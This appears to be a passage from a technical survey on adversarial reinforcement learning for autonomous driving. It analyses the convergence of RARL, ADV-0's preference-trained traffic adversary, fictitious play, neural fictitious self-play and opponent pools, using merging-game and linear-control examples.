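The estimate alternates between 12 and 4 forever, while the true equilibrium, $(a_1, u_2)$, is worth 8. This happens because the value 12 is computed as if the adversary will keep making a mistake. That makes staying in the game look too valuable, so the driving policy avoids the action that might end it. But starting from a pair worth between 6 and 10 leads straight to the equilibrium.

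Hoffman and Karp's scheme avoids the problem because it evaluates $a_1$ against the adversary's best reply, which gives 8. In the next table $a_1$ is still the best choice, so the procedure stops. In general, each value is a return that the driving policy can guarantee, and the improvement step never lowers it. *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (2013) notes that, in games where the players move in turn and see everything, the scheme never repeats a policy before it stops. There are finitely many policies, so it must finish.

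This safety takes a lot of computation, because every evaluation requires solving a complete one-player problem for the adversary. Winnicki and Srikant cite a result that the number of such problems can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in driving, that is on the order of a hundred full adversary training runs.

Winnicki and Srikant prove that a method requiring less computation also works. It keeps the naive evaluation but looks several steps ahead before choosing new policies, with both sides playing optimally at each of those steps. In the example, looking three steps ahead changes the estimates from 12 to 8.5 and from 4 to 7.5, and either new estimate leads to the equilibrium. Lookahead is practical in Go because a program has exact rules and a finite list of moves, but a traffic simulator with continuous steering would need a good approximation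 of it.

Ren and colleagues instead soften the worst case by replacing the adversary's best reply with an average weighted heavily towards the most harmful actions. For a policy with a true worst case of 7.00 in the same game, the softened estimate is 7.62 with strong smoothing and about 7.06 with weak smoothing. They prove convergence for the version that stores values in a table, but not for the neural-network version.

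Ren and colleagues class RARL with the naive scheme because RARL's critic evaluates the current pair of policies, not the driving policy's worst case. RARL also improves its driving policy against a frozen adversary instead of solving a matrix game at each state, so neither convergence proof applies to it.

### RARL in linear control

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL's alternation on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A controller tries to keep a state $x$ near zero while an adversary pushes it away:

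$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t.$$

Here $x$ can represent a car's distance from the lane centre, $u$ the steering and $w$ a disturbance. The controller minimises the cost at each step, $Qx^2 + R_u u^2 - R_w w^2$, and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. In the one-dimensional case, a single number defines each policy: $K$ in $u = -Kx$ and $L$ in $w = -Lx$. The state shrinks towards zero if $|A - BK - CL|$ is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1.

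Every point where both gradients of this cost vanish is an equilibrium, even though the cost is neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$. It is therefore far better behaved than a driving objective, but RARL can still fail on it in two ways. Both examples use $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$, with an equilibrium near $K = -5.50$, $L = 0.88$.

In one example, the controller starts at $K = -4.6$. Without an adversary, this controller works well, since each step reduces the error to 63% of its previous value. The adversary then raises $L$, and once $L$ passes about 2.5, the error grows at every step. The adversary can increase the cost without limit, so it has no best response to converge to.

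The other example starts from $K = -6.6$, which can withstand the strongest adversary. The adversary settles at $L = -2.56$. If that adversary is then frozen, improving the controller eventually makes the system unstable, even in infinitesimal steps. This happens because the cost function rewards the controller for the adversary's effort, and the frozen adversary pushes harder as the error grows. Once $|K|$ falls below about 3.5, the controller gains by letting the error grow. A zero-sum driving reward that penalised the adversary for its effort could create the same incentive. The bonus that Ma and colleagues gave their adversary for small disturbances does not, because it leaves the driving policy's reward unchanged.

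Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a different schedule, in which the adversary trains to its best response after each small update to the controller. If the initial controller can withstand the worst adversary, every later one can too, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. This is the fast-adversary condition again, plus a requirement on the initial controller. In their example, even simultaneous updates converged from a suitable start. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies convergence for actor-critic learning, again in the linear-quadratic case.

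Near the centre of a lane, a car's motion is roughly linear, so these failures are a reasonable warning for lane keeping under disturbances. A linear model fits traffic that brakes and cuts in much less well. The result still suggests that pre-training in ordinary traffic may not be enough, because the controller at $K = -4.6$ was also competent until the adversary was introduced. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can then make the final policy less robust, so the paper constrains the training.

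### ADV-0's adversary and training loop

*ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, March 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply softened responses to adversarial traffic. The paper was later retitled *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. Like CAT, the method uses a pre-trained traffic predictor to propose 32 trajectories for one opposing car in each recorded scene, but ADV-0 also trains the predictor further.

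For a scene $X$, the adversary chooses a distribution $G$ over trajectories $Y$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\left[J(\mu,Y)\right] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the driving policy's return. The second penalises departures from $G_{\text{ref}}$, the original predictor, which stands for plausible traffic. The solution is a *Gibbs distribution*:

$$G^*(Y\mid X) = \frac{1}{Z(X)}\,G_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\mu,Y)}{\tau}\right),$$

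where $Z(X)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose normal traffic stays in its lane 90% of the time, giving the driving policy a return of 50, and cuts in 10% of the time, giving a return of 40. At $\tau = 5$ the adversary cuts in about 45% of the time. At $\tau = 1$ it does so almost always.

Nobody can compute $Z(X)$ over all possible trajectories, so ADV-0 trains the predictor on comparisons. It takes pairs of candidates for the same scene and labels the one with the lower estimated return the winner, $Y_w$, and the other the loser, $Y_l$. The loss for a pair is

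$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)} - \log\frac{G(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right).$$

$Z(X)$ is the same for both trajectories, so it cancels. Engineers use the same method to train language models on human preferences.

The full loop works like this:

1. After every five updates of the driving policy, freeze it and train the predictor for five passes, using batches of 32 scenes. Keep only pairs whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are clearly apart.
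2. Freeze the predictor. For each driving episode, generate 32 candidates and draw one with probability proportional to $\exp(-\hat J/0.1)$, where $\hat J$ is the estimated return.
3. Run the episode with the opposing car on that trajectory, and update the driving policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Because simulating every candidate would take too long, ADV-0 overlays each one on the driving policy's five most recent paths through the scene and checks for collisions and lost progress. In a test against 12,800 simulations, this method ordered 80% of clearly different pairs correctly and found the most harmful of the 32 candidates 61% of the time.

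The softening may be very weak. The driving policy loses 10 points for a collision, and at a temperature of 0.1, a one-point difference in return makes the more harmful trajectory about 22,000 times as likely, unless the code rescales the returns first. Nie and colleagues found that 0.1 worked better than always choosing the worst case, so some useful variety must remain, perhaps because many candidates have nearly equal estimated returns.

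### What the contraction theorem proves

Nie and colleagues state that, under exact optimisation, ADV-0 converges to a unique equilibrium. Their proof concerns an operator that takes any estimate $V$ of the driving policy's future return and produces a new one:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = \max_{a}\,\min_{G}\left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\left[V(s')\right] + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

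Suppose two estimates differ by at most $\Delta$ in any state. Discounting reduces the difference to at most $\gamma\Delta$, and neither the softened minimum nor the maximum over actions can enlarge it. The operator is therefore a *contraction*. Applying it repeatedly makes any starting estimate converge to the same fixed point, and the error falls by at least 1% per application when $\gamma = 0.99$.

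That argument is sound, but it shows that repeated application of the operator converges, which is not the procedure ADV-0 runs. ADV-0 trains the driving policy against a frozen adversary, whereas the operator has the adversary adapt to every action the policy considers.

In the merging game, alternating training cycles forever even though the operator contracts and both sides optimise exactly. The game has only one decision, so $V$ plays no part and applying the operator once reaches the fixed point. With $\tau = 1$ and a traffic prior that treats the two attacks as equally likely, the Gibbs adversary closes the front gap 67% of the time against a policy that merges ahead, so the best response is to merge behind. Against a policy that merges behind, the adversary closes the front gap 40% of the time, so the best response is to merge ahead again.

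In longer games, too, a contracting operator does not guarantee that alternating updates converge. The standard minimax operator in Van der Wal's counterexample is a contraction with a factor of 0.75, but naive policy iteration still cycles.

ADV-0 would come closer to a real convergence guarantee if it trained the adversary to its optimum before each small update of the driving policy. The KL penalty gives the adversary a unique best response, so once the adversary has fully adapted, a small step that improves the driving policy against it also improves the policy's softened worst case. In the merging example with $\tau = 1$, such steps converge to a policy that merges ahead about 20% of the time. But ADV-0 updates the driving policy five times for each adversary phase and never trains the adversary to its optimum.

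There are other gaps between the theorem and the code, some of which Nie and colleagues discuss themselves:

- The operator lets the adversary choose afresh at every state. In the simulator, the opposing car commits to a whole trajectory before the episode starts and cannot exploit a mistake made halfway through. The theorem's equilibrium therefore belongs to a different game.
- The theorem adds the KL term to the driving policy's value, and the implementation leaves it out of the reward. This is harmless if the adversary commits in advance, because the driving policy then has no influence on the term. It matters in the theorem's game, where the driving policy can steer towards states in which the adversary pays a larger penalty.
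- The preference loss matches the Gibbs distribution only if the less harmful trajectory sometimes wins a comparison. In ADV-0 the one with the lower estimated return always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the predictor moves further from normal traffic. In practice, small and infrequent updates probably hold it back.

A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the return in real traffic, assuming the original predictor matches that traffic. The bound subtracts a penalty proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 140 times the product of the largest possible return and that square root, so the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.0002.

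### ADV-0's test results

Nie and colleagues trained driving policies on 400 scenes with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each. They tested the policies on 100 other scenes in five kinds of traffic: plain recordings, and attacks from ADV-0, CAT, SAGE and a rule-based generator.

| Traffic used in training | Crash rate, average of all five | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, average |
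|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.240 | 0.159 | 71.0% |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 0.258 | 0.167 | 68.3% |
| CAT | 0.279 | 0.183 | 67.6% |
| Rule-based attacks | 0.287 | 0.201 | 65.0% |
| Recordings only | 0.320 | 0.209 | 64.4% |

ADV-0 had a lower average crash rate than CAT with all six algorithms, and its policies completed more of the route, so they didn't avoid crashes by stopping. They also crashed less often than CAT's policies under CAT's attacks (0.271 against 0.313). On risky scenes taken from real recordings, with other cars reacting to the policy, near misses occurred in 63% of episodes for ADV-0 and 83% for CAT. This is good evidence that ADV-0 produces better driving policies than CAT does.

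The evidence that a learning adversary helps is weaker. About half of the improvement over CAT remains when the predictor stays frozen, so that half must come from choosing attacks by their effect on the full return. Preference learning accounts for the other half, and more than half of that gain comes from a single algorithm, TD3. An adversary that never adapts to the improving policy can apparently do harm. When Nie and colleagues, using TD3, trained the predictor once against the initial driving policy and then froze it, the crash rate was 0.378, worse than training on recordings alone (0.344) and far worse than full ADV-0 (0.255).

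None of these figures measures convergence. Nie and colleagues tested the checkpoint that did best in validation, which is sensible but would hide any later decline in the policy's performance. They also left RARL out of the comparison, partly because a standard adversary trained from scratch failed to converge in preliminary experiments.

The ADV-0 stability test extended training to two million steps, and none of the five ADV-0 runs diverged. None of the five CAT runs diverged either, and CAT's predictor never learns, so the test doesn't show that ADV-0's design made training stable. Five runs are also too few to rule out frequent divergence. Even if 45% of all runs diverged, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five.

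A cycle doesn't diverge. Success rates in the merging game stay between 0.2 and 0.9. Average returns can even look flat, because the policy may be relearning one defence in some of the 400 training scenes while losing another elsewhere, and the changes can cancel out.

Nie and colleagues show that the adversary's trajectories become less likely under the original predictor as training goes on, which is some evidence against a return to early attacks. This likelihood would not reveal an adversary that alternates between two equally rare attacks, such as cutting in from the left and from the right. Detecting that would take a cross-play matrix of saved driving policies and saved predictors.

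## Training against the opponent's average behaviour

Plain alternation fails in the merging game because each side learns only against the other's latest choice. In *fictitious play*, each side instead trains against the other's average behaviour so far. Brown introduced the method in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) as a way to compute equilibria, and published it more widely in 1951. In most later work, both players update simultaneously, but Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (2007) that Brown had them update in turns, as in alternating training.

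### Ten rounds of the merging game

In the version of the game with waiting, merging ahead succeeds, as before, 20% of the time against a closed front gap and 90% against a closed rear gap. Merging behind succeeds 80% and 40% of the time, and waiting succeeds 60% of the time against either. The driving policy starts by merging ahead. In each later round, it makes the choice that would have succeeded most often against all the adversary's past attacks. After each choice, the adversary picks the attack that would have done the most damage to all the driving policy's choices so far. The driving policy breaks ties by waiting, and the adversary breaks them by closing the front gap.

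| Round | Driving policy | Gap the adversary closes | Share of front-gap attacks so far | Worst-case success of the driving policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead | front | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 2 | behind | front | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 3 | behind | rear | 0.67 | 0.567 |
| 4 | behind | rear | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 5 | wait | rear | 0.40 | 0.540 |
| 6 | ahead | front | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| 7 | wait | front | 0.57 | 0.571 |
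| 8 | behind | rear | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 9 | wait | rear | 0.44 | 0.578 |
| 10 | wait | rear | 0.40 | 0.580 |

By round 5 the adversary has used each attack twice. Against this mix, waiting does as well as merging behind, so the driving policy waits, which it would never do against a single attack.

After ten rounds, the driving policy has merged ahead 20% of the time, merged behind 40% and waited 40%. A driver who plays this mixture succeeds at least 58% of the time, whatever the adversary does. The driver's equilibrium strategy is to always wait, which guarantees 60%. The adversary has closed the front gap in 40% of rounds, just below its equilibrium range of 43% to 50%.

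By round 100, the driving policy has waited 79 times and its average behaviour guarantees 59.4%. The policy merges only when the adversary's average leaves the equilibrium range. This happens less and less often because each new round moves the average less.

### Robinson's theorem and the speed of convergence

Progress can be measured as the best success rate that any driving policy could achieve against the adversary's average behaviour, minus the worst-case success rate of the driving policy's average behaviour. This gap is the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities, so it is zero only at an equilibrium. After round 10 it is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04.

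Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the gap shrinks to zero in every zero-sum game with finitely many options, whether the players update together or in turns. The proof uses induction on the size of the game. It divides play into long stretches of equal length and tracks the cumulative gap, which is the gap multiplied by the number of rounds played.

- If some option is never a best response during a stretch, then that stretch is fictitious play in a smaller game, where the theorem already holds. The cumulative gap therefore grows only slightly.
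- If every option is a best response at some point in the stretch, the total scores of all the options must end up close together. The cumulative gap is then below a fixed limit, however long play has lasted.

Either way, the cumulative gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap per round goes to zero. Robinson adds that updating in turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

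The theorem gives little information about how quickly the gap shrinks. If the two sides have $m$ and $n$ options, its proof implies a bound on the gap that shrinks like $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds. Halving this bound takes eight times as many rounds in the merging game, and $2^{198}$ times as many with 100 policies on each side.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, so four times as many rounds would halve the gap. Daskalakis and Pan found an exception in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but only by breaking ties in the least helpful way at each step. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that the conjecture probably holds under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

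*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten options per side in which no ties occur after the first move and the gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options per side in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, so no single rate of this form holds for all games. The proof was checked in the Lean proof assistant. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds in the game with 20 options per side, and 256 times as many in the game with 76.

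These are artificial games, and nothing suggests that driving resembles them. But fictitious play is slow even in rock-paper-scissors. Wang shows that it chooses one option for $6k+1$ rounds, the next for $6k+3$ and the third for $6k+5$, then starts again with $k$ one larger. Play therefore keeps cycling in longer and longer runs, and only the average converges. Wang's formulas imply that the exploitability of the average is about $2/(3\sqrt{t})$ after $t$ rounds, so reducing it to 0.01 takes around 4,400 rounds. In driving, each round would ideally contain a full training run for each side.

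Smaller steps seem to help. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Christopher Harris with showing in 1998 that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of $1/t$.

### Shapley's general-sum game

Robinson's theorem needs zero-sum rewards. Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, which appeared as a journal-style chapter in 1964, gave a small general-sum game in which the averages never converge. Each entry lists the row player's reward, then the column player's:

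| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. Suppose fictitious play starts at row 1, column 1. The row player is winning and stays in row 1, while the column player eventually switches to column 3. Now the column player is winning, so the row player eventually switches to row 3. Play then moves to row 3, column 2; row 2, column 2; and row 2, column 1, before returning to the start.

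Runs also lengthen in rock-paper-scissors, but each one makes up a shrinking share of the history. In Shapley's game, each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so runs become nearly ten times as long over a full cycle of six. The latest run therefore always makes up a large part of the history and keeps pulling the average away from equilibrium. The average ends up following a loop. At one corner of it, the row player's average frequencies for the three actions are roughly 13%, 59% and 28%, instead of a third each.

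Shapley's intuition was that fictitious play fails in this way only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. Many driving games have both. For instance, if the adversary earns reward only for collisions and the driving policy also earns reward for speed, the two may agree that some outcomes are better than others. Robinson's theorem no longer rules out failure in such a game, but fictitious play won't necessarily fail. The theorem still applies when the game is zero-sum except for a bonus to the adversary that the driving policy cannot influence.

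### Averaging behaviour instead of weights

In a tabular game, averaging means counting how often a player made each choice. It is less obvious what to average with neural networks. Averaging the weights does not work, as we saw with the car that steers between two merges.

Averaging the saved policies' action probabilities in each situation can also misrepresent their average behaviour. Suppose one saved driving policy always moves into the left lane and accelerates there. Another moves left in only 10% of episodes and brakes when it does. If one of the two is chosen at random for each episode, with equal probability, the car reaches the left lane in 55% of episodes and accelerates there in 50%. It therefore accelerates in about 91% of the episodes in which it reaches that lane. A plain average of the two policies' probabilities in that lane would give 50%.

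Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, give the correct rule. Let $x_1(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi_1$ makes all the choices needed to reach situation $s$, and define $x_2(s)$ in the same way for $\pi_2$. If the program draws the policies with probabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the combined policy is

$$\sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + \lambda_2 x_2(s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\lambda_1 x_1(s) + \lambda_2 x_2(s)}.$$

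A policy therefore counts for more in situations that it reaches more often. In a test on a small poker game over 400,000 iterations, plain averaging gave noisy results, while the correct weighting reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

The rule assumes that each player remembers its own earlier observations and actions. In the example of the car that must choose the same side of an obstacle at two successive moments, one saved policy always goes left, another always goes right, and both always succeed. An average policy that has access to its first choice will repeat it and also succeed every time. Without that information, it picks a side at random at both moments and fails half the time. Drawing one saved policy and using it for the whole episode avoids this problem, but requires storing all the policies.

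### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces exact calculation with learning. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run episodes in which the players mix their average policies with their latest best responses. Store what each player experienced in one memory and how it acted in another.
2. Use reinforcement learning on the first memory to find an approximate best response to the opponent's average.
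3. Use supervised learning on the second memory to update the model of the player's own average behaviour.

The weighting in the formula above happens automatically, because a policy that rarely reaches the left lane contributes few left-lane examples to the memory.

Learned best responses are never exact, but training can still converge. Heinrich and colleagues build on a result by Leslie and Collins (2006), which allows errors in both the best responses and the averages as long as they shrink towards zero over time.

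Averaging also makes these errors easier to reduce, because it slows the non-stationarity. At iteration $k$, the latest best response typically makes up only $1/k$ of the opponent's average, so the new learning problem is nearly the same as the old one. Suppose the best and worst possible returns differ by $R$, and the current policy falls short of a best response by $\epsilon$. After an update that gives the newest behaviour weight $\alpha$, the shortfall is at most

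$$\epsilon + \alpha(R - \epsilon).$$

If success rates lie between 0 and 1, an exact best response at iteration 99 therefore has a success rate at iteration 100 at most 0.01 below that of the new best response. Under plain alternation, $\alpha$ is 1, and the bound allows a best response to one opponent to fail completely against the next. Heinrich and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of training per iteration is enough to guarantee convergence.

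### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) turned this into a method for deep networks called neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each player has two networks. The *best-response network* estimates the value of each action and learns by off-policy reinforcement learning. The *average-policy network* learns to imitate the player's past best responses, so it outputs the action probabilities of their average.

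The best-response network needs data on the current opponent, so its buffer discards the oldest entries first. The average-policy network needs data on the player's whole history, which soon becomes too large to store, so NFSP fills its buffer by *reservoir sampling*. Once the buffer holds $N$ entries, the program stores the $n$-th entry overall with probability $N/n$, overwriting an old entry at random. Every action the best response has played is then equally likely to be in the buffer.

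Suppose each round of the merging game adds 1,000 of the adversary's actions to a buffer that holds 2,000. After nine rounds, a buffer of the most recent actions contains only those from rounds 8 and 9, when the adversary always closed the rear gap. The driving policy would respond by merging ahead, which has a worst case of 20%. A reservoir of the same size contains about 222 actions from each round. Front-gap attacks make up 44% of these actions, and the best response to that mixture is to wait.

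NFSP players all learn at the same time and should face each other's average policies, but if they all played only their average policies, they would generate no new best-response data to add to those averages. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each player use its best response in 10% of episodes and its average policy in the rest. The average-policy network learns only from the best-response episodes. This mixing also shifts the behaviour that opponents train against slightly in the direction the average policy is changing, which can make fictitious play more stable.

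In tests on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, NFSP's exploitability fell to 0.06, which the exact method typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach. The best-response memory held up to 200,000 entries and the reservoir up to two million. Replacing the reservoir with a window of recent behaviour made training diverge. Raising the share of best-response episodes from 10% to 50% stalled progress.

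Training by plain alternation and averaging the checkpoints afterwards does not work in general. Heinrich and Silver trained DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in self-play, and fitted an average-policy network to its behaviour without using that network in the games. Neither DQN's latest policy nor its average approached an equilibrium. They attribute this to the training data, because players who always use their latest policy see a narrow and fast-changing range of situations. In the merging game, plain alternation never produces a policy that waits, so no average of its policies can wait either.

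NFSP also needs many iterations. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that exact fictitious play solved matching pennies, a game with two options per side, in 200 iterations, while NFSP needed more than 3,000. NFSP needed more than 10,000 for rock-paper-scissors.

### Which policy to deploy

Robinson's theorem applies to the averages, so the average driving policy is the one to deploy. Fictitious self-play likewise returns the average policy when training ends, and the latest best response is used only to build that average.

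The 90th round of the merging game shows how much worse the best response can do than the average policy in the worst case. By then the adversary has closed the front gap in 42.7% of rounds, slightly below its equilibrium range. Against that average, the driving policy's best response is to merge ahead, which beats waiting by 0.001. But a new adversary could cut the success rate of merging ahead to 20%, while the driving policy's average still guarantees 59%. More training does not fix this. Near equilibrium, several options do almost equally well against the opponent's average, so tiny differences determine which is the best response, regardless of how it does in the worst case.

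The latest best response can still do well against a particular opponent. In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, Heinrich and Silver played NFSP's policies against a strong program called SmooCT. The average policy improved steadily and eventually lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (a standard bet) per hand. The best response was more erratic but often did better, with losses mostly between 0 and 50 thousandths. However, a score against one program doesn't show how a policy would do against its worst-case opponent.

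A third candidate always takes the average policy's most probable action. In the same test it lost only about 20 thousandths per hand. It might appeal to an engineer who wants a deterministic driving policy. After 100 rounds of the merging game, it would correctly choose to wait. But if waiting were not an option, the most probable action at equilibrium would be merging behind, which has a worst case of 40%, compared with 58% for the mixture.

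The average policy has a drawback for driving, because it also imitates the clumsy policies from early in training. After 100 equally weighted rounds, the first five still supply 5% of its behaviour. Starting from a competent driver helps, as does giving recent behaviour more weight. Heinrich and Silver used this weighting for Texas hold'em, but in Leduc hold'em it made the results noisier.

### RARL against NFSP on an empty road

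Ma and colleagues compared NFSP with RARL in their lane-changing task, where the adversary disturbs the car's steering and acceleration and there is no other traffic. The car starts in the middle of a straight three-lane road at 10 metres per second and must stay in or move to a randomly chosen lane. Each episode lasts up to ten seconds and is divided into steps of 0.05 seconds. The adversary can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.6 metres per second squared and its steering by up to 4 degrees.

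At each step, the driving policy receives a reward of up to 3 for its position in the target lane and up to 0.5 for speed, with deductions for heavy steering, hard acceleration and pointing too far off course. Leaving the road deducts 5 from the reward, ends the episode and counts as a failure. Besides the zero-sum game, Ma and colleagues set up a second game in which the adversary also receives a cooperative reward of 3 for each of the two disturbances that stays below its limit.

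They trained five driving policies. Four covered the combinations of the two algorithms and the two rewards, and the fifth was a baseline given 15,000 iterations of ordinary training without disturbances. RARL and NFSP both ran for 4,000 rounds, updating each side five times per round with a batch size of 400. Under NFSP, each side also had a reservoir of 20,000 entries. If the batch size counts time steps, each side generated eight million steps, and each NFSP reservoir held about five from each round by the end.

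Their version of NFSP trains the two policies in strict alternation. The driving policy's best response trains against the adversary's average-policy network, then the adversary's best response trains against the driving policy's average. Each best response generates its own data during its phase, so the 10% rule from poker is unnecessary.

In the main test, each driving policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it. The policy from NFSP with the cooperative reward had no failures and an average reward of about 400, out of a maximum of roughly 700 for a full episode. With 500 test episodes, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The baseline started with a high reward and no failures but got worse quickly as the adversary learned. The RARL policies received about the same reward as the baseline, and the cooperative reward lowered the failure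 rate.

Three further tests used disturbances that did not come from a learned adversary:

- Under random disturbances concentrated near the limit, NFSP with the cooperative reward again had no collisions. The baseline was nearly as safe, though its reward fell faster.
- When the steering could change by at most 4.5 degrees per step, as a rough model of a real test vehicle, many of the adversarially trained policies were less safe than the baseline. NFSP with the cooperative reward was safer, at a small cost in reward.
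- Varying the distance between the axles gave a similar result.

Averaging and the cooperative reward worked well only in combination. NFSP with a zero-sum reward did poorly on both safety and efficiency, and Ma and colleagues count RARL with the cooperative reward among the methods that performed poorly overall. They suggest that a zero-sum adversary becomes too strong for the driving policy to recover from, while the combination lets both sides change more smoothly and end up closer to equilibrium. That is plausible, but they did not measure the distance to equilibrium, and one training run per method is weak evidence that the two changes interact.

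The cooperative reward was meant to produce an adversary that causes failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but it may have changed the game more than intended. A disturbance at 99% of the limit earns the same bonus as no disturbance at all. An adversary that stays under both limits receives 6 per step and loses at most 3.5, even against a perfect driver. It gains at least 2.5 for every step the episode continues, whereas forcing the car off the road earns 5 only once. Unless the episode is almost over, this adversary does better by keeping the car on the road. Part of the benefit could come from training against a milder opponent.

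The main test also provides little evidence about the average driving policy, because Ma and colleagues tested NFSP's best response. In that test, averaging could help only by changing the opponents the driving policy had trained against. Robinson's guarantee would not apply to the result even in a zero-sum game.

The average-policy networks are also limited because they output a bell curve, which cannot represent an even mix of hard left and hard right. If the adversary had steered fully left in half the rounds and fully right in the rest, about 38% of the steering values drawn from the fitted curve would be below half strength. Adversarial traffic would make this worse, because the average of a cut-in from the left and a cut-in from the right is a car that stays between them. An average-policy network for traffic would need an output with several peaks, such as a probability for each of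 a fixed set of trajectories.

Some later driving work has looked for stability elsewhere, as Fan and colleagues did with IGCARL's constraints on the driving policy.

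## Replaying stored opponents

Engineers can keep frozen copies of earlier adversaries instead of fitting one network to the adversary's average behaviour. The program draws one copy at the start of each episode, so the driving policy keeps practising against attacks that the current adversary no longer uses.

### Transitions, scenarios and opponents

"Replay" can refer to stored transitions, stored scenarios or stored opponents. A *transition* records one time step: the state, the actions, the reward and the next state. It includes only the result of the action the old driver took. If that driver braked gently when a car cut in, the transition doesn't show what would have happened if it had swerved. Labelling transitions by round, as Foerster and colleagues did, helps the critic but cannot add the result of swerving.

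A *scenario* records a starting scene and the paths of the other vehicles. The driving policy can try new actions in it, but the other vehicles keep to their paths. For example, Hu and colleagues start from 500 recorded scenes and generate variants with sudden cut-ins.

A stored opponent is a saved policy. It no longer learns, but it still chooses each action from the current state, so it can react to the new driver.

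Suppose a car in the next lane starts 10 metres ahead of the driving policy's car, travels at 20 metres per second and cuts in after two seconds. The old driver also travelled at 20 metres per second, so the gap was 10 metres. Compare this recording with a stored policy that adjusts its speed to stay 10 metres ahead and then cuts in (ignoring the cars' lengths):

| New driver's speed | Gap when the recorded car cuts in | Gap when the stored policy cuts in |
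|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 25 m/s | 0 m | 10 m |

A driver can beat the recording by slowing down for two seconds, without learning anything about cut-ins. If the driver goes faster, the recorded car hits it from the side because it cannot react. The stored policy presents the same challenge whether the driver keeps its original speed, slows down or speeds up. A saved copy of ADV-0's trajectory predictor falls between the two, because it can generate an attack for any scene but commits to the whole path before the episode starts.

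Fine-tuning on stored scenarios can still greatly reduce collisions. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary against one fixed driving policy, kept the dangerous scenes it produced, and fine-tuned the policy on them. On routes not used in training, the collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. But they fine-tuned the policy separately for each of eight types of scene, so the result doesn't show whether one policy could learn to handle all eight and retain that ability. They also tested on existing scenes rather than against a new adversary.

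### Running an opponent pool

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes an opponent pool by two rules. One sets the probability of drawing each stored policy, and the other, the "curator", decides which policies enter and leave. In alternating training, the procedure could look like this:

1. Start the pool with ordinary traffic and train a first adversary.
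2. At the start of each driving episode, use the current adversary with probability $c$. Otherwise, draw an opponent from the pool. Keep the same opponent until the episode ends.
3. After the driving phase, copy the current adversary into the pool, then train it against the updated driving policy.
4. If the pool exceeds its size limit, remove a member.
5. Return to step 2.

The adversary can train against a pool of old driving policies in the same way, which should help it keep its old attacks.

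Saving one copy per round is a reasonable default. Copies taken after every small update are nearly identical, while infrequent saving can miss an attack that the adversary used only briefly.

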